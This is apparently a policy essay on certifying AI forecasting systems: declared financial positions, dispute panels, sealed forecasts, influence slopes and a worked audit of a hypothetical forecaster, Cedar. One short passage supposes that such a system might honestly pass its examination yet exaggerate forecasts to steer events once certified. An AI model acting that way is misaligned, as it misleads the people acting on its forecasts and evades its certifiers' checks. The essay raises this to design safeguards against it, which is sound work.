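Resolvers, and staff who can see or change the forecasts, shouldn't hold any position in the events. The developer and the operator, if separate, may have legitimate reasons to trade, so they can declare their positions instead. The declaration should cover bets and any shares or contracts whose value depends heavily on the outcome. It should also cover customers who provide at least 10% of either company's revenue, a threshold borrowed from US rules on rating agencies' clients.

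The certifier needs the size, direction and date of each position. It should receive these in confidence within a day, because publishing a developer's bet immediately would give traders another forecast to follow. The certifier publishes the total after the question resolves. If the developer, the operator or a large customer stood to gain more than $10,000 from either outcome, the question goes into a separate group.

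Some companies will hide their bets, so the certifier needs a way to check. US exchanges must collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027, according to Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026). An applicant could agree to let exchanges confirm its declarations. Knowing who is trading can help an exchange respond quickly. When videos appeared to show a political candidate betting on his own candidacy on Kalshi in May 2025, the exchange contacted him the same day, according to Mondo Visione's *CFTC Enforcement Division Issues Prediction Markets Advisory* (2026). On a crypto market, a company can prove that it owns the wallets it declares but not that it has no others.

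### Disputes, sealed forecasts and separate scores

Anyone can dispute an outcome for 30 days after the resolver declares it. A panel that hasn't seen the forecasts then upholds the outcome, corrects it, voids the question or leaves it open. The panel also rechecks the questions on which the applicant and the comparison forecasters disagreed most, along with a random sample. Because voiding questions can improve an overconfident forecaster's score, the certifier publishes every voided question with its forecasts.

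The certifier runs the deposited system itself and seals at least a fifth of the forecasts, choosing them at random after the system has made them. Most should come from fields where people act on the published forecasts, because comparing sealed and published forecasts is most informative there. Urgent safety warnings are exempt.

Before the system forecasts anything, the certifier also decides which outcomes its forecasts could influence. For example, a forecast of a bank run could influence the outcome if depositors are likely to see it, but a forecast of last month's inflation figure could not. The certifier treats doubtful cases as open to influence unless it seals the forecast. It reports scores for outcomes open to influence separately and doesn't use the published forecasts in that group as evidence of greater skill. If one decision-maker acts on the forecasts, conditional or joint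 scoring may give a fairer result.

### How a credential can undermine itself

A forecaster usually builds its track record before many people trust its forecasts. The credential then gives it more influence, because more people read its forecasts and take them more seriously.

Suppose an AI system called Cedar forecasts medicine shortages. While it is obscure, 2% of pharmacies read its forecasts and move their own estimates 10% of the way towards them. Pharmacies that expect a shortage stock up, so the true chance of a shortage rises by 0.8 points for each percentage point that all pharmacies add to their estimates. The influence slope is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.0016. If pharmacies think an antibiotic has a 20% chance of running short and Cedar correctly forecasts 40%, publishing the forecast raises the true chance by only 0.03 points.

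After certification, 70% of pharmacies read Cedar's forecasts and move 60% of the way towards them, so the slope rises to 0.336. If Cedar publishes 40%, the true chance becomes 46.7%. Cedar would have to publish about 50% for its forecast to be correct after publication, and a shortage would then be ten points more likely than if Cedar had published nothing. Cedar's track record from before certification was accurate, but it showed how well Cedar predicted shortages it had almost no part in causing.

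The incentive to steer events also grows, roughly with the square of the influence slope for most events. A system whose training made it sensitive to that incentive might have behaved honestly throughout its examination because it had almost nothing to gain by exaggerating.

Certification can also make a good forecaster look worse. If the market price is 20% and the true chance is 40%, an accurate forecast beats the market's expected Brier score by 0.04. Once traders trust the forecaster and move the price to 38%, that advantage falls to 0.0004, even though the forecaster is as skilful as before. A certifier that looked only at published forecasts might withdraw the credential for poor results. The forecaster might then lose its readers, see its results recover and be certified again.

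Sealed forecasts break this cycle by showing whether the forecaster's underlying skill has changed. The certificate should also state the size and type of audience the forecaster had during the examination. Customers should avoid acting automatically when a forecast crosses a threshold. US lawmakers took a similar view of credit ratings after the 2008 crisis and, in the Dodd-Frank Act, required federal agencies to remove references to ratings from their rules.

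### When to examine a forecaster again

A credential should expire after a year. The certifier should examine the forecaster sooner if:

- the developer changes the underlying model, the training or the search tools;
- the number of readers who can affect the events doubles;
- a government, exchange or large company starts to act automatically on the forecasts;
- the money in related markets doubles;
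- market prices start to move regularly when the forecaster publishes;
- its sealed and published scores, each measured against the same comparison forecasters, differ by more than two standard errors.

Annual reviews alone would be too slow, because a question whose source was safe at one review might be worth tampering with before the next if trading grows quickly. Dai and colleagues cite figures showing that combined monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion by April 2026.

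The re-examination can be limited to what changed. A new model needs a fresh set of sealed questions, but if readership among pharmacies suddenly rises, the certifier needs to re-examine only the shortage forecasts. During the investigation, the certifier can suspend the credential for that field and leave the rest in force.

### An audit of 1,000 questions

Suppose Cedar's developer applies for a general credential and wants to advertise its system as "more accurate than expert human forecasters". Cedar and a panel of experienced human forecasters answer the same 1,000 questions. The certifier places each question in one group. For the 140 questions in widely read fields, it publishes a random half of both sides' forecasts and seals the rest.

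| Group | Questions | Cedar's Brier score | Human panel's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sturdy source, no dispute, little chance of influence | 700 | 0.115 | 0.117 |
| Fragile source | 120 | 0.100 | 0.112 |
| Disputed outcome | 40 | 0.150 | 0.220 |
| Widely read field, forecasts sealed | 70 | 0.100 | 0.105 |
| Widely read field, forecasts published | 70 | 0.060 | 0.095 |
| All questions | 1,000 | 0.110 | 0.118 |

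Cedar leads by 0.008 overall, but its lead is much smaller on the 700 ordinary questions than in most of the other groups. If the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.12 per question, the overall lead is 2.2 standard errors, and many people would accept the advertisement on that basis.

The auditor removes the 70 published forecasts in widely read fields from the skill comparison. Cedar led by 0.035 on these and by only 0.005 on the sealed ones. The difference between those leads is about 1.5 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap this large roughly one time in seven. That is a good reason not to base a claim about skill on the published group, though it doesn't establish that Cedar influenced events.

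Next the auditor checks the fragile sources against independent evidence. Two of the 120 outcomes were recorded wrongly, and eight have no second source. Cedar had given those two recorded outcomes 90% and the humans had given them 80%, so correcting them worsens both scores. The review panel then takes the 40 disputes. It upholds 29 outcomes, reverses five and leaves six open. On the five reversals, Cedar had given the wrong answer 85% and the humans had given it 45%, so the reversals worsen Cedar's score more than the humans'.

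That leaves 14 open outcomes. On ten of them, Cedar gave the recorded outcome 75% and the humans gave it 50%. On the other four, the figures were reversed. The auditor scores each one both ways to find Cedar's best and worst results.

| Stage of the audit | Questions | Cedar | Human panel | Cedar's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline score | 1,000 | 0.1097 | 0.1181 | 0.0084 |
| Remove published forecasts in widely read fields | 930 | 0.1134 | 0.1199 | 0.0064 |
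| Correct seven outcomes | 930 | 0.1189 | 0.1206 | 0.0017 |
| Score 14 open outcomes both ways | 930 | 0.1189–0.1243 | 0.1206–0.1228 | −0.0037 to 0.0039 |

Correcting seven questions, fewer than 1% of the total, removes almost three-quarters of the lead that remained after the first step. Either side could now be ahead. Adding the usual margin for chance, 0.0077 in each direction, widens the AI's range to between 0.011 worse than the humans and 0.012 better.

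The auditor also rechecks 150 of the 700 ordinary questions, the 50 where the two sides' forecasts differed most and 100 chosen at random, and finds no errors. The other 550 may still contain a few mistakes, but these would probably matter less because the forecasts were closer together.

The developer can't use its advertisement. The certificate could instead read:

"On 930 questions that its forecasts were unlikely to affect, Cedar version 3 was about as accurate as a panel of experienced human forecasters. Its average Brier score was between 0.011 worse and 0.012 better than the panel's. We report separately on 70 published forecasts that may have affected events. Cedar's better score on these is not evidence of greater skill. Fourteen outcomes remain open. This certificate expires in 12 months, or earlier if the system or its audience changes substantially."

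The certifier would attach the scores for each group, the disputed questions, the declared financial positions and the number of questions from each field. A company that wants forecasts of medicine shortages should look at those results rather than assume the overall score applies.

### Objections

**A small team could not afford this procedure alone.** Suppose three people each spend an hour on every fragile or disputed question, and a resolver spends 13 minutes on each of the 150 other checks. The work takes about 510 hours, or $51,000 at $100 an hour, not counting the time to write the questions. A company selling forecasts to banks could afford that. Most of the cost depends on the number of questions rather than the number of applicants, so ten applicants who answer the same set could pay about $5,000 each. A cheaper certificate with 200 sealed questions would also be useful, provided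 it disclosed the wider margin of error.

Strict admission rules could fill the examination with questions about sports results and official statistics. The procedure reduces this danger by keeping fragile and influential questions and reporting their scores separately. Some danger remains because some important questions, especially about wars, have no trustworthy source for their outcomes. The certifier should then refuse to make a claim about that field, even if this disappoints customers, and shouldn't treat a high score on sports as evidence of skill there.

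A system that warns of floods may look inaccurate because people heed its warnings and prevent the floods. Moving those warnings out of the main score stops them from counting against the system, but the developer still gets no credit for the system's most valuable work. Sealed forecasts for rivers where nobody can alter the flow could provide some evidence of skill, as could conditional forecasts of what happens with and without a release from the reservoir. Even then, the certifier may only be able to confirm that the system forecasts river flow well, and may have to let the people who used its warnings judge their value.

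Developers will want every failed forecast classed as a successful warning and every correct one classed as pure skill, so the certifier has to assign questions to groups before it sees any forecasts and publish the scores for every group. A developer might still publicise its forecasts in a field where it is weak to move later questions in that field into the influence group. The certifier can respond by sealing more forecasts in that field, so that the weakness shows in the main score again.

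A developer could also enter many versions and reveal only the best. ForecastBench accepts anonymous entries, which is reasonable for research but makes such selective reporting easy. If ten equally accurate systems each take a separate 1,000-question examination, luck alone will make the top scorer look about 0.006 better than it is, which is most of Cedar's headline lead. Certifiers should therefore make applicants register every attempt and publish the failures and withdrawals.

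Developers who dislike these rules might go to a more lenient certifier. The CFTC has a similar worry about exchanges, and its proposal treats the risk of driving trading offshore as a reason not to ban a contract. A certifier can compete without lowering its standards by publishing its questions, outcomes and corrections after the examination, so that customers can ask why a rival doesn't publish its own.
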